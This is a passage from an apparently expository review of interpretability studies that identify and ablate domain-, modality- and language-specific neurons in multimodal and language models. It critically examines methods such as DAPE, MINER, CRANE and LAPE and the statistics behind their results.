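Huo and colleagues describe *MMNeuron* as the first study of domain-specific neurons in multimodal models. They switched off the neurons with the lowest domain entropy (DAPE) in LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP to see what changed. LLaVA-NeXT passes images to its language model through a simple projector, while InstructBLIP uses a Q-Former, a small transformer that extracts image features based on the question.

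### Five visual domains

| Domain | Dataset | Images | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes | VQAv2 | Ordinary photographs | Accuracy |
| Medicine | PMC-VQA | CT scans, X-rays and similar | Accuracy |
| Driving | LingoQA | Views from a car's camera | Lingo-Judge, an automatic grader |
| Documents | DocVQA | Charts, records and pages of text | Similarity in spelling to the right answer |
| Remote sensing | RS-VQA | Satellite and aerial images | Accuracy |

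For LLaVA-NeXT, each domain supplied about 20 million tokens. All five datasets consist of questions about images, so the type of task stays roughly constant. Only the driving questions come with several images each, so a neuron that responds to a series of images could be mistaken for a driving neuron.

The table below shows how many neurons Huo and colleagues assigned to each domain. A neuron can count towards more than one.

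| Part of the model | Everyday | Medicine | Driving | Documents | Remote sensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT: encoder | 65 | 233 | 168 | 409 | 465 |
| LLaVA-NeXT: projector | 8 | 13 | 13 | 11 | 20 |
| LLaVA-NeXT: language model | 683 | 915 | 1,536 | 423 | 2,120 |
| InstructBLIP: encoder | 94 | 488 | 279 | 916 | 891 |
| InstructBLIP: Q-Former | 39 | 206 | 334 | 175 | 72 |
| InstructBLIP: language model | 410 | 774 | 1,567 | 556 | 1,419 |

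Huo and colleagues interpret a high count of specialised neurons as a sign that a domain is demanding, and a low count as a sign that the model handles it with general-purpose features. By this interpretation, remote sensing is the hardest domain for every part of LLaVA-NeXT, and driving is the hardest for InstructBLIP's language model.

The ranking of domains by neuron count depends too much on the cut-off for the counts to be a good measure of how demanding each domain is. An appendix repeats the selection with the lowest 5% of neurons instead of the lowest 1%, and the domain with the most neurons changes in four of the six model parts. Documents overtake remote sensing in LLaVA-NeXT's encoder, and remote sensing drops from first place to fourth in its projector. Remote sensing stays first in LLaVA-NeXT's language model, but its lead over everyday scenes shrinks from about three times as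 many neurons to 1.3 times as many.

### Where the neurons are, and the three-stage account

In the vision encoders, most of the selected neurons are in the early and middle layers, with document neurons concentrated closest to the input. Huo and colleagues suggest that processing documents depends on simple features such as lines and shapes, while medical and remote-sensing images require concepts such as organs and buildings. This fits the usual view that deeper layers of vision networks represent more abstract features. Huo and colleagues also found that the number of driving neurons rises near the end of InstructBLIP's Q-Former, and guess that the model struggles with the wording of driving questions.

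In the language models, the number of selected neurons per layer has two turning points, one in the middle layers and one near the output. Huo and colleagues base a three-stage account on them:

1. The first layers bring the image features into line with the model's representations of words. Around the first turning point, many domain-specific neurons process what is particular to each domain.
2. The model then works with more general features, and the number of domain-specific neurons drops sharply.
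3. In the last layers the model prepares its answer, and the number rises again.

Huo and colleagues selected the neurons using DAPE, an entropy score that measures how one neuron's firing is spread over five domains. The logit lens had no part in this selection. They used it to check the account by measuring a different entropy, which describes how the probabilities decoded from a whole hidden state are spread over the vocabulary.

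In one example, InstructBLIP received an aerial image of New York. At an image position, the place names "Hermann" and "Baltimore" were among the top candidate tokens. The most likely token in the last layer was the end-of-text marker, with a probability below 40%. At the last text position, the top token was the correct answer, "no". Image positions generally had higher entropy than text positions, and Huo and colleagues conclude that an image token may represent a mixture of concepts rather than one word.

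The average entropies do follow the proposed stages to some extent. They start high, fall steeply in the middle layers and rise slightly at the end. But a high entropy in the early layers is also what one would expect if the lens simply decodes those layers badly, as Belrose and colleagues found in text models. The numbers for a larger LLaVA-NeXT, with 13 billion parameters, raise a problem for the third stage:

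| Average entropy | Layer 0 | Layer 11 | Layer 28 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image tokens | 8.27 | 8.38 | 3.34 | 3.62 |
| Text tokens | 8.18 | 8.47 | 2.44 | 2.27 |

Huo and colleagues attribute the final rise in entropy to the model choosing its next token. In this model, however, entropy rises between layers 28 and 40 only for image tokens, where there is no answer to choose, and continues to fall for text tokens.

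The neuron counts may also have a simpler explanation. The 1% cut applies to the language model as a whole, so a layer could have more selected neurons just because it has many rarely active ones. Shuffling the domain labels would test this. The three stages are a reasonable hypothesis, but the only evidence for them is two curves with similar turning points. Testing the hypothesis would require intervening at different depths, for example by ablating the selected neurons in one stage at a time.

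### What ablation did to the answers

Huo and colleagues next set each domain's selected neurons to zero and asked the models questions from that domain. Most scores changed little. The largest falls they highlight were 4.0 points for LLaVA-NeXT on remote sensing, from 42.5 to 38.5, and 2.6 points for InstructBLIP on driving. Some scores rose, including InstructBLIP's medical accuracy, which went from 28.1 to 32.6 without the medical neurons in its language model, to 32.4 without those in its Q-Former, and to 30.9 without those in all three parts of the model.

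Huo and colleagues' abstract, which they kept in the published version, describes the effect as a "10% change of accuracy at most". It doesn't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative change, and neither reading fits well.

| Result | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT, remote sensing: 42.5 to 38.5 | −4.0 | −9.4% |
| InstructBLIP, medicine: 28.1 to 32.6 | +4.5 | +16.0% |
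| LLaVA-NeXT, driving: 20.6 to 24.2 | +3.6 | +17.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B, remote sensing: 54.2 to 48.3 | −5.9 | −10.9% |

None of these changes comes near 10 percentage points. If the 10% is read as a relative change, it fits the remote-sensing result in the first row, but both gains are then well above the stated maximum. The word "change" also doesn't show whether performance rose or fell, so someone who read only the abstract might think that adjusting the neurons had made the models 10% better.

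The 13-billion-parameter model gives a somewhat clearer picture:

| Neurons ablated | Everyday | Medicine | Driving | Remote sensing | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 34.8 | 37.2 | 54.2 | 74.7 |
| Encoder | 84.1 | 33.8 | 34.0 | 51.2 | 74.4 |
| Projector | 84.1 | 34.8 | 35.9 | 54.2 | 74.7 |
| Language model | 83.6 | 33.8 | 36.2 | 48.3 | 75.4 |
| All three | 84.1 | 31.8 | 33.5 | 50.2 | 75.0 |

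Here no score rises by more than 0.7 points, and remote sensing again shows the largest fall. This is the paper's best evidence that some of the selected neurons matter to their domain. But the remote sensing score fell less when neurons in all three parts were ablated than when only the language model's were, which is odd if each set contributes something useful.

Chance may explain part of this. Every score in the everyday, medical and remote-sensing columns matches, after rounding, a whole number of correct answers out of 201. If the test had 201 questions per domain, the 5.9-point fall amounts to 12 questions. An accuracy of about 50% on a test that size has a standard error of 3.5 points, although comparing the same questions before and after ablation can be more precise. Huo and colleagues report no error bars and no accuracy scores after ablating random neurons, so it's hard to say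 which of the smaller changes are real, or whether ablating any 3,000 neurons would have had the same effect.

### Do the models underuse what they know about a domain?

The paper's main conclusion is that both models fail to make full use of domain-specific information. The argument rests on a contrast between the small changes in accuracy and a larger change inside the model. To measure the latter, Huo and colleagues compared the last layer's hidden states before and after ablation:

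$$d = \frac{\lVert H_n - H_d \rVert}{\lVert H_n \rVert}$$

Here $H_n$ is the normal state and $H_d$ is the state with the neurons switched off. A value of 50% means the state moved by half its own length. The researchers reason that if switching the neurons off moves the state a long way but the answers stay the same, the model must have been ignoring much of what the neurons supplied.

| Neurons ablated | Shift in LLaVA-NeXT | Shift in InstructBLIP |
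|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 17.19–49.90% | 2.44–26.11% |
| Projector or Q-Former | 0.0% | 2.93–14.58% |
| Language model | 0.01–0.10% | 6.84–12.13% |
| All three | 17.19–49.90% | 8.00–29.04% |
| Equal number of random neurons, all three parts | 8.41–32.76% | 5.13–14.85% |

The ranges cover the five domains. In LLaVA-NeXT, the whole shift comes from the encoder. Ablating the 2,120 remote-sensing neurons in its language model moved the final state by only 0.02%. The argument assumes a large internal change that has little effect on the answers, so its premise fails for the language model. A simpler explanation is that these neurons add very little to the residual stream, and DAPE does not measure how much a neuron adds.

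Ablating random neurons shifted LLaVA-NeXT's state hundreds of times as far as ablating the selected language-model neurons did, but the random neurons came from all three parts of the model, and those in the encoder may have caused nearly all of the shift. A fair control for the language model would ablate random neurons only there. The comparison is fair for all three parts together, where ablating the selected neurons shifted the state 1.5 to 3 times as far as ablating random ones. This suggests that DAPE found encoder neurons with more influence than average, but it also means that a good part of the shift has nothing to do with specialisation.

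The encoder results are compatible with underuse, since a shift of up to half the state's length had only a modest effect on accuracy. But the size of a shift doesn't measure lost information. The state can move a long way in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to almost zero, or in ways that raise the scores of competing answers by similar amounts. The rest of the encoder may also supply the same information, so the model could be using it fully and still answer correctly without the ablated neurons. And if a model was mostly guessing from the wording of the question, damage to the image features would have little effect on its accuracy.

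The strangest result came from LLaVA-NeXT's projector, where ablating the 13 driving neurons moved the final state by 0.0% but raised the driving score from 20.6 to 24.2. If the final state really didn't change, the answers shouldn't have changed either, except where two tokens were almost tied. The two measurements may have used different inputs or positions. The answers may also have varied randomly, since the paper reports a temperature of 0.9, which matters if the models sampled their answers. In either case, the score changed by 3.6 points without a measurable internal change, and the 4.0-point fall in remote sensing is barely larger. This also weakens the claim of underuse, because the accuracy scores are too unreliable to show how much the ablation affected the answers.

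The gains don't support underuse very well either. If InstructBLIP answers medical questions better without its medical neurons, either those neurons were interfering with its answers or the difference is noise. Neither would mean the model had neglected something useful. Models may well fail to use information they encode, but Veikherman and colleagues' comparison of image tokens with answers tests this much more directly than comparing the length of a shift with a change in accuracy.

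### How later papers describe the study

Later surveys describe *MMNeuron* with varying accuracy. *Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) correctly describes it as a study that used DAPE to identify neurons and then tested their effect on visual question answering. In *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025) discuss it under the heading of the logit lens and write that Huo and colleagues adapted the lens to find neurons specialised for different domains "to enhance model training".

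Huo and colleagues selected neurons with DAPE, deliberately using models without further fine-tuning, and trained nothing themselves. They hope their findings will help to develop better models in future work. Wang and colleagues found neurons by masking objects in pictures, and report better visual question answering after changing activations. Because they used a different selection method, their gain doesn't show that neurons selected with DAPE are useful for training.

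### Sorting neurons by modality

*MINER* (Huang, Huo and colleagues, 2024) criticises searches like *MMNeuron* for assigning each example to a single class. A domain such as medicine is a property of the whole input, but one input can contain several modalities. *MINER* also criticises these searches for using activation probability, which ignores how strongly a neuron fires.

Their method scores the feedforward neurons of the language model separately for each modality. It divides the tokens into text, image, video, audio and "special" tokens, such as the markers that separate turns in a conversation. For each group, it combines up to five metrics:

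- the share of tokens on which the neuron's activation is above zero;
- the average activation;
- the highest activation;
- an average that gives more weight to tokens that receive more attention;
- an average weighted by the attention that the tokens pay to others.

It then adds up the scores over many examples and selects the highest-scoring neurons. The four selection rules differ in whether they require the same number of neurons from every layer or every modality.

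Separating the tokens in this way doesn't fully separate the information, because attention copies some of the image's content to the positions of later words. A neuron that is active on text tokens may therefore be responding to the picture. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that most information stays within its own group. They support this assumption by showing that attention is much stronger within groups than between them. But even a small amount of attention between groups can carry a detail the answer depends on.

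The method was tested on Qwen2-VL, which accepts images and video, and Qwen2-Audio. Setting the 2% of neurons it selected to zero lowered Qwen2-VL's average score from 0.56 to as little as 0.24, and Qwen2-Audio's from 0.69 to 0.31. Setting a random 2% to zero had almost no effect. Most of the selected neurons were in the early layers, with a small group near the end.

The choice of metric made a great difference. In one comparison, the score stayed at about 0.90 when Huang and colleagues masked random neurons.

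| Metric used to select neurons | Score after masking, over the four rules |
|---|---|
| Activation probability | 0.88–0.89 |
| Average activation | 0.85–0.89 |
| Highest activation | 0.66–0.85 |
| Average and highest, equally weighted | 0.17–0.83 |
| All five, equally weighted | 0.86–0.90 |

Neurons chosen by activation probability alone were hardly more important than random ones. This supports the second criticism but doesn't test DAPE, because Huang and colleagues chose the neurons with the highest probability, while DAPE selects those whose probability differs most between domains. The score of 0.17 also deserves some caution because it came from a single selection rule, and the same metrics gave 0.81 to 0.83 with the other three.

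More seriously, the method never compares modalities. It selects neurons that score highly for images, but they may score just as highly for text, so the selection doesn't establish that they are "modality-specific". Huang and colleagues also masked the neurons for all modalities together in their main experiments, so the resulting damage can't show that image neurons matter mainly for images.

Some results suggest that the selected neurons matter to almost everything the model does. Masking neurons selected with a set of questions about videos lowered Qwen2-VL's accuracy on MMLU, a text-only exam, from 0.69 to 0.44, while masking neurons selected with MMLU itself lowered it only to 0.59. In Qwen2-Audio, masking any of the selected sets reduced MMLU accuracy from 0.40 to 0.01 or less. Random guessing would score about 0.25, since MMLU offers four options per question. A score near zero suggests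 that the model had stopped giving answers in a usable form, possibly because the masked set included neurons chosen for the special tokens that structure a conversation.

Metrics based on average and highest activation favour the most active neurons, which Armstrong and colleagues excluded from their own search. Unless these neurons are excluded, a large drop in performance is easy to produce and tells us little about specialisation.

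Huang and colleagues masked the neurons of individual modalities in one further experiment, on image captions. Performance fell further with each modality they added, but each addition also left fewer neurons working. Masking one modality's neurons also reduced the attention flowing from its tokens to the last position. This is better evidence of a specific effect, though it concerns attention rather than the quality of the answers. A stronger test would mask equal numbers of image and text neurons separately and compare the damage on tasks with and without images.

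In *Unveiling Multimodal Processing*, Wu, Su and colleagues convert multimodal models into mixture-of-experts models with many small experts, each a group of neurons, and plot how often each expert is active for different modalities. They associate frequently active experts with basic logic and rarely active ones with domain-specific concepts. If they are right, a minimum activation threshold like LAPE's could exclude some of the most specialised neurons.

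### One fact, asked in words or with a picture

*Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* labels neurons by the kind of prompt in which they contribute strongly to the answer, rather than by whether they fire at image positions, on words, or both. A text neuron contributes strongly when the question names its subject, a visual neuron when the question refers to something in a picture without naming it, and a multimodal neuron when the subject is both named in the question and shown in the picture. The study measures all three at the last position.

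For instance, a question about the Angora rabbit's country of origin can either name the rabbit or show a photograph of it. In InstructBLIP, the 50 most important neurons for the two versions had an overlap of just 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the top 1,000 had an overlap of 0.022. When the question included both the name and the picture, the top neurons were almost the same as for the picture alone, with an overlap of about 0.93.

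The neurons also differed in depth. In InstructBLIP, text questions relied mostly on late layers, while questions with a picture relied more on early ones. LLaVA and Qwen-VL used late layers in all three cases. LLaVA also had a low overlap between text and picture, but Qwen-VL's was around 0.3, so the separation varies considerably between models.

The paper concludes that a model stores the same fact in separate pathways for text and images, but the overlap alone doesn't establish this. For the rabbit, InstructBLIP's top text neuron was linked to the words "England", "Australia", "Germany" and "Italy", which suit a question about countries. Its top visual neuron was linked to "hole", "golf" and "course", so it may contribute to the output without storing where Angora rabbits come from. In LLaVA, the top multimodal neuron was the same as the top text neuron, the opposite of the pattern in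 InstructBLIP. Measuring the overlap between two unrelated facts that both come with a picture would help. If it were also close to 0.93, the visual neurons would mostly reflect the presence of an image.

Editing experiments test the idea more directly. The researchers chose a false answer for each question and adjusted the output vectors of 20 to 40 selected neurons until the model gave it. They did this in two stages, one for the text neurons and one for the visual neurons. The results after the first stage show how far a change made through one kind of question carries over to the other:

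| Model | Neurons edited | New answer to text questions | New answer to questions with a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | Text | 88.7% | 60.7% |
| InstructBLIP | Visual | 86.7% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA | Text | 65.9% | 25.8% |
| LLaVA | Visual | 63.9% | 88.5% |

Editing the visual neurons changed 64% of the text answers in LLaVA and 87% in InstructBLIP, so the pathways are not fully separate, even in InstructBLIP, where the overlap was about 0.02. The transfer was weaker in the other direction, especially in LLaVA, where editing the text neurons changed only a quarter of the answers to questions with a picture. Transfer was also mixed with FiNE, an existing neuron-editing method. In InstructBLIP, its edits worked on 86.5% of the questions with a picture and 68.3% of those without. In LLaVA, they worked on 97.0% and 92.7%, a much smaller gap.

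These results are more consistent with partly separate routes to an answer than with two isolated stores. However, they don't show where the original fact was stored. A new answer doesn't prove that the edited neurons held the old one, as with the edit that made LLaVA call a bird a cat. The comparison of editing locations also didn't include random neurons. In one failed edit, the researchers tried to edit the fact that the common yellowthroat is a New World warbler. The neuron they selected promoted "war", "Ward" and "Walker", so it seems to have responded to the first letters of "warbler" rather than to anything about birds.

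Other evidence points to more sharing. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference* (2026) compares language models with vision-language models on multi-step reasoning problems and finds that more than half of the most active neurons are the same in both. Amplifying the shared neurons had consistent effects on the concepts the models expressed, which suggests that these neurons contribute to the output. This result may be compatible with the low overlap for single facts, because neurons that support reasoning in general are likely to be active on many problems, while recognising a rabbit in a photograph and reading the word "rabbit" are different tasks, at least at first. The two studies also rank neurons differently, one by how active they are and the other by their direct contribution to a particular word.

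The choice of task may matter as much as the choice of score. Wang, Hu and Jiang point out in *From Heads to Neurons* that most searches in vision-language models examine one task, which makes it difficult to compare a neuron's importance across tasks. They also object to scoring each neuron in isolation, because a neuron's output depends on its input, which varies with the task. *MMNeuron* compares five domains, but only through question answering. A neuron it labels as medical might contribute nothing when the same model captions an X-ray instead of answering a question about it.

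## Does switching the neurons off harm only their own domain?

If a model does worse on medical questions after researchers ablate its "medical" neurons, it needed at least some of them to answer those questions. But the neurons may not be specific to medicine, because ablating them could have harmed the model's answers in every other domain too. Huo and colleagues tested each visual domain's neurons only on that domain, and Huang and colleagues mostly masked the neurons of all modalities together, so neither study can rule this out. Researchers studying text models have more often tested other domains too, but the findings of three studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether models have specialised neurons at all.

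### What to put in the neuron's place

Zero is the simplest replacement for a neuron's activation, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that it is arbitrary, since there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for the model. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5.0 on most text and 5.2 on medical text. Setting it to 5.0 removes only the 0.2 that distinguishes medical text, while setting it to zero also removes a large constant that later layers may rely on in every domain.

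*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads, makes the same distinction by splitting an activation into a reference average and a deviation from it:

$$m(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Zero ablation removes both $\mu$ and $\delta(x)$, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. The effect of mean ablation also depends on which texts are used to compute $\mu$. If they are French, a French neuron stays at its usual French level and most of its signal survives. If they are in other languages, that signal is removed. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) switches a model's output language by setting the source language's neurons to their average on text in other languages, and the target language's neurons to their average on text in the target language.

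A third option is to swap in the neuron's activation from a different input, which keeps the value within its normal range. But if the other input has a different correct answer, the swap also gives the model evidence for the wrong answer, so accuracy can fall much further than if the neuron merely stopped contributing. Optimal ablation instead uses the constant that harms the model least, which makes any remaining damage harder to blame on the replacement.

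Even with a well-chosen replacement value, ablating one important neuron can have little effect, because other parts of the model may compensate. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for such backups among the attention heads of GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone identified the backups poorly, with an AUC between 0.60 and 0.75 depending on the replacement value (0.5 is chance). A ranking that took account of other ablated heads scored 0.94 to 0.97. A small effect from ablating one neuron is therefore weak evidence that the neuron is unimportant, which is one reason to ablate whole sets.

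### Random neurons and the damage matrix

A good random control uses several random draws of neurons, each matched to the tested neurons in number, layer and activity. After an ablation that severely damaged its models' language modelling, *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) suggests two further checks: varying the number of ablated neurons, and comparing different sets at the point where they have done equal damage to the model overall.

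To test whether the harm is specific, one ablates each domain's neurons in turn and measures performance in every domain. The results form a damage matrix with the entries

$$\Delta_{A \to B} = \mathrm{loss}_B(\text{neurons of } A \text{ ablated}) - \mathrm{loss}_B(\text{random neurons ablated})$$

The diagonal entries, where $A$ and $B$ are the same, measure harm to the neurons' own domain. In this invented example, higher numbers mean more damage:

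| Neurons ablated | Damage on French | Damage on Chinese | Damage on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Chinese | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Only the French set harms just its own domain when switched off. Switching off the Chinese set does nearly as much damage in other domains as in Chinese, which a test on Chinese alone would miss. The code neurons may fire only on code, but the model still works when they are switched off.

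In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025), zeroing the 1% of neurons with the highest average activation lowered medical performance by 20%, and zeroing 5% lowered it by 62.6%. The paper takes this as evidence that a small subset of neurons carries important medical information. But the most active neurons are also the most likely to matter to every domain, and telling the two explanations apart requires scores from other domains too.

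Some multimodal studies do make the comparison. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) covers 25 cultural groups and three model architectures. Masking a culture's neurons reduced performance mainly on questions about that culture, while masking random neurons had little effect. The masked models still generally answered in the multiple-choice format, so the drop was not simply a general failure to respond properly. The same check would have been useful in *MINER*, where masked models scored far below random guessing.

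### CRANE: testing language neurons by their effect

In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) argue that activation-based searches do not distinguish a neuron's preference for a language from its importance to that language. They require "functional necessity", meaning that masking a set of neurons must harm the target language more than other languages when the number of neurons masked is the same.

To find candidates, they use layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the model's output score and divides it among the neurons that contributed, working backwards through the layers so that the total stays constant:

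$$\sum R^{(l)} = \sum R^{(l-1)}$$

For example, if an output has a relevance of 10, two neurons in an earlier layer might receive 7 and 3. Le and Li do this for many texts in each language and compute the kurtosis of each neuron's relevance values, which is high if a few texts have extreme values. They normalise the values within each layer and keep neurons that exceed a threshold for the target language.

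Kurtosis is an odd measure of importance. A neuron that contributed strongly and equally to every Chinese sentence would score low. Le and Li use it only to nominate candidates, however, and leave the actual test to masking. They score the outcome with a measure called LangSpec-F1. If $D$ is the fall on the target language, $D_{\max}$ the largest fall on any other language and $S$ the target's original score, then

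$$P = \frac{D}{D + D_{\max}} \qquad R = \frac{D}{S} \qquad \text{LangSpec-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Masking the Vietnamese neurons in Llama-2 7B lowered the Vietnamese score from 37.2% to 22.3%. The largest drop in any other language was 10.6 points, in English. This gives $P = 0.58$ and $R = 0.40$, so the LangSpec-F1 is 0.47. The table shows the percentage-point changes for all the neuron sets, including random sets of the same size.

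| Neurons masked | English (MMLU) | Chinese (C-Eval) | Vietnamese (Belebele) | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPE, English | 0.0 | −1.2 | −0.1 | 0.00 |
| LAPE, Chinese | +0.1 | −0.6 | +0.6 | 0.03 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | −0.3 | −0.9 | +1.1 | 0.00 |
| CRANE, English | −11.0 | −6.7 | −9.1 | 0.33 |
| CRANE, Chinese | −2.1 | −1.6 | −3.8 | 0.08 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | −10.6 | −6.5 | −14.9 | 0.47 |
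| Random, compared with English | −3.3 | −2.9 | −0.4 | 0.13 |
| Random, compared with Chinese | −2.0 | −3.1 | −1.2 | 0.15 |
| Random, compared with Vietnamese | −0.9 | −2.0 | −1.2 | 0.06 |

The neurons that LAPE selected were less important on these tests than random neurons. This is a serious result because many searches, including DAPE, have copied LAPE's score. LAPE's neurons also had little effect when Le and Li masked them in the chat version of the model and had GPT-4o grade its answers to open questions. The neurons' LangSpec-F1 never exceeded 0.03, though Le and Li report no random sets of neurons for comparison in that model.

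The neurons CRANE identifies are clearly important, but not very specific to one language. The Chinese set scored below random, and masking it harmed English and Vietnamese more than Chinese. Masking the English or Vietnamese set harmed all three languages. LangSpec-F1 is also a lenient measure. In the chat model, masking the English neurons lowered scores by 2.0 points out of 10 in English, 2.4 in Chinese and 3.8 in Vietnamese, yet the set still had a LangSpec-F1 of 0.30.

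The choice of tests also causes problems. Each language has a different exam, and the Vietnamese one, Belebele, tests reading comprehension, so a set of neurons that supports reading comprehension could appear to be specialised for Vietnamese. The unmasked model scored only 34.7% on C-Eval, where guessing gives about 25%, which leaves little room to detect damage to Chinese.

LAPE appears to find some neurons that a model needs. In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification*, neurons chosen by both LAPE and the paper's own method had more selective effects than those chosen by only one of them. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) applied a LAPE-style score to an audio model. On a set of emotional speech recordings, silencing the neurons for anger and happiness lowered accuracy on those emotions, with minor changes for the others, while silencing random neurons had smaller, scattered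 effects.

*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* suggests that a selected set can mix neurons with different effects. The researchers compared the language neurons identified using normal text with those identified using shuffled text. Zeroing the neurons common to both did far more harm than zeroing matched random ones. Zeroing those identified only with normal text had weaker effects, and in English and French it improved the model's predictions.

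### Languages and code against academic subjects

Armstrong and colleagues ran the same test on academic subjects and on languages and code, in three instruction-tuned models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. No neuron had more than 60% of its activity on one of four academic subjects, while 0.65% to 1.14% of neurons passed that threshold for English, Spanish, Chinese or code. For the ablation, they zeroed the 2% of neurons with the highest share of activity on each domain and subtracted the effect of zeroing a random 2%.

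For the languages and code, they measured damage as the increase in the model's average prediction error per token, in nats:

| Model | Average damage to own domain | Average damage to other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.82 | −0.012 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.19 | −0.060 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.37 | +0.006 |

Masking the Chinese neurons in Mistral raised the loss on Chinese text by 8.58 nats, which makes the correct next token about 5,300 times less likely on average ($e^{8.58}$). The same mask raised the loss on English text by only 0.013 nats, making the correct token about 1% less likely.

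The abstract also cites damage ratios of up to 595:1, but these are less informative because the denominator is close to zero, and a change of a few thousandths of a nat would double or halve the ratio. The near-zero damage elsewhere also follows partly from how the neurons were chosen, since setting a neuron to zero can hardly change the model's English if that neuron is almost inactive on English. The more surprising finding is how badly the model did on Chinese without these neurons.

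Between about 86% and 92% of the masked neurons fell short of the 60% criterion for specialisation and had only a milder domain preference. The four masked sets each contained 2% of the model's neurons, or 8% in total, but at most 1.14% of neurons met the criterion. The damage from masking therefore doesn't show what the most exclusive neurons do by themselves.

Masking the code neurons also harmed maths. Armstrong and colleagues gave the models 150 school-level maths problems written in English. Masking the code neurons lowered accuracy by 16 to 24 points more than masking random neurons did, while masking the English neurons changed accuracy by +1.3, −13.3 and −2.0 points in the three models. The matrix has no column for maths, so by that test alone the code neurons would have appeared to be specific to code.

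For academic subjects, the damage was more specific to the masked subject than the paper suggests. The paper calls the damage matrices "flat", but masking a subject's neurons lowered accuracy on that subject by an average of 12 to 18 points, compared with 3 to 8 points on the others. The paper also states that the ratio between the two never exceeded 2.4, which can't be right, because the model with the least damage to other subjects (3.1 points) lost at least 12.1 points on the masked subject, a ratio of at least 3.9.

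A few large entries could raise the average on the diagonal even without specialisation, and the elementary-science neurons damaged every subject. For the other three subjects, the paper describes damage on and off the diagonal as similar in size. Still, "weak and uneven" would describe these matrices better than "flat". They are also hard to compare with the language results, because prediction error can rise without limit, while multiple-choice accuracy stops falling near the guessing rate. Measuring prediction error on biology and history texts would put both kinds of domain on the same scale.

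The small overlap between the language sets, at most 0.0029 on a scale from 0 to 1, is weak evidence of modularity. Most pairs of subject sets overlapped just as little. These values are below the overlap of about 0.010 expected for two random sets of 2%. Below-chance overlap is expected because each neuron's shares must add up to 100%, so a high share for one domain leaves less for the others.

Three other claims need care:

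- The introduction says that 2% of neurons carry about 94% of the maximum damage across all four language domains and all three models, while the results section gives an average of 72%. The higher figure is close to the one for Chinese in Mistral, the most concentrated case, so 72% is the safer general estimate.
- Damage to a set's own domain grew with model size, but the three models come from different companies and had different training data. Three numbers in random order would increase one time in six. Testing several sizes from one family would be more convincing.
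- All comparisons rely on one random mask per model. On the maths problems, that mask raised Qwen's accuracy from 30.7% to 36.0%, a reminder of how noisy 150 questions can be.

None of this threatens the main result for languages, where the effects are far too large to come from an unlucky random mask.

### Grammar and three kinds of reasoning

Han and colleagues used attribution patching on 46 tasks to estimate each neuron's effect on the answer. In six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, they selected the top 0.1% of neurons for one task (1,311 to 2,523 neurons), altered them, and tested the model, always on a different task. Their control was neurons from other domains, which is stricter than using random neurons because every set has a strong effect on some task.

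On average, accuracy fell by 25.9 points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not.

| Domain of the altered neurons | Fall on other tasks in that domain | Fall on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language (mostly grammar and word forms) | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

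"Language" here means using English correctly, not telling English from Chinese. The average of 25.9 depends heavily on formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks and therefore about two-thirds of the same-domain pairs. Weighting the domains equally would lower the average to about 19. For social reasoning, the difference was not statistically significant in either direction tested (p = 0.07 and 0.15).

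The size of these falls also depends on the replacement. Han and colleagues swapped in the activations from a near-identical prompt with a different answer, so on "86 + 15" the altered neurons took the values they have on "86 + 16". In Qwen2.5-32B, they compared this with zero and mean ablation:

| Fall within the domain | Swapped | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 6.2 | 8.0 |
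| Language | 19.6 | 8.5 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

Zero and mean ablation of the top physical-reasoning neurons still harmed their own domain more than others, where scores fell by only 0.6 to 0.7 points. But physical-reasoning scores fell by only two to four points, so the model could largely do without these neurons. The swap shows that they carry information about the answer, while zero and mean ablation are better evidence of how much the model needs them. Other parts of the model may compensate when the neurons are ablated, which would explain part of the gap between the swap and ablation results.

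The selectivity is strongest among the top-ranked neurons. Swapping the top 5% in Qwen2.5-32B lowered accuracy by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 points outside it, a ratio of 2.6. The ratio for the top 0.1% was 9.0.

They also asked the same model to explain in free text how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they zeroed its language neurons, the model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes. Zeroing its physical-reasoning neurons instead led it to write grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions.

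Similar wording could also explain why tasks in the same domain share neurons. Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by how many neurons they shared and compared the groups with the four domains, using an index that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. This grouping scored 0.78, while grouping by the best measure of prompt similarity scored 0.39. Similar meaning alone therefore doesn't explain the result. The prompt format could still contribute, because seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples before the question.

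### Mixture-of-experts models and the importance of format

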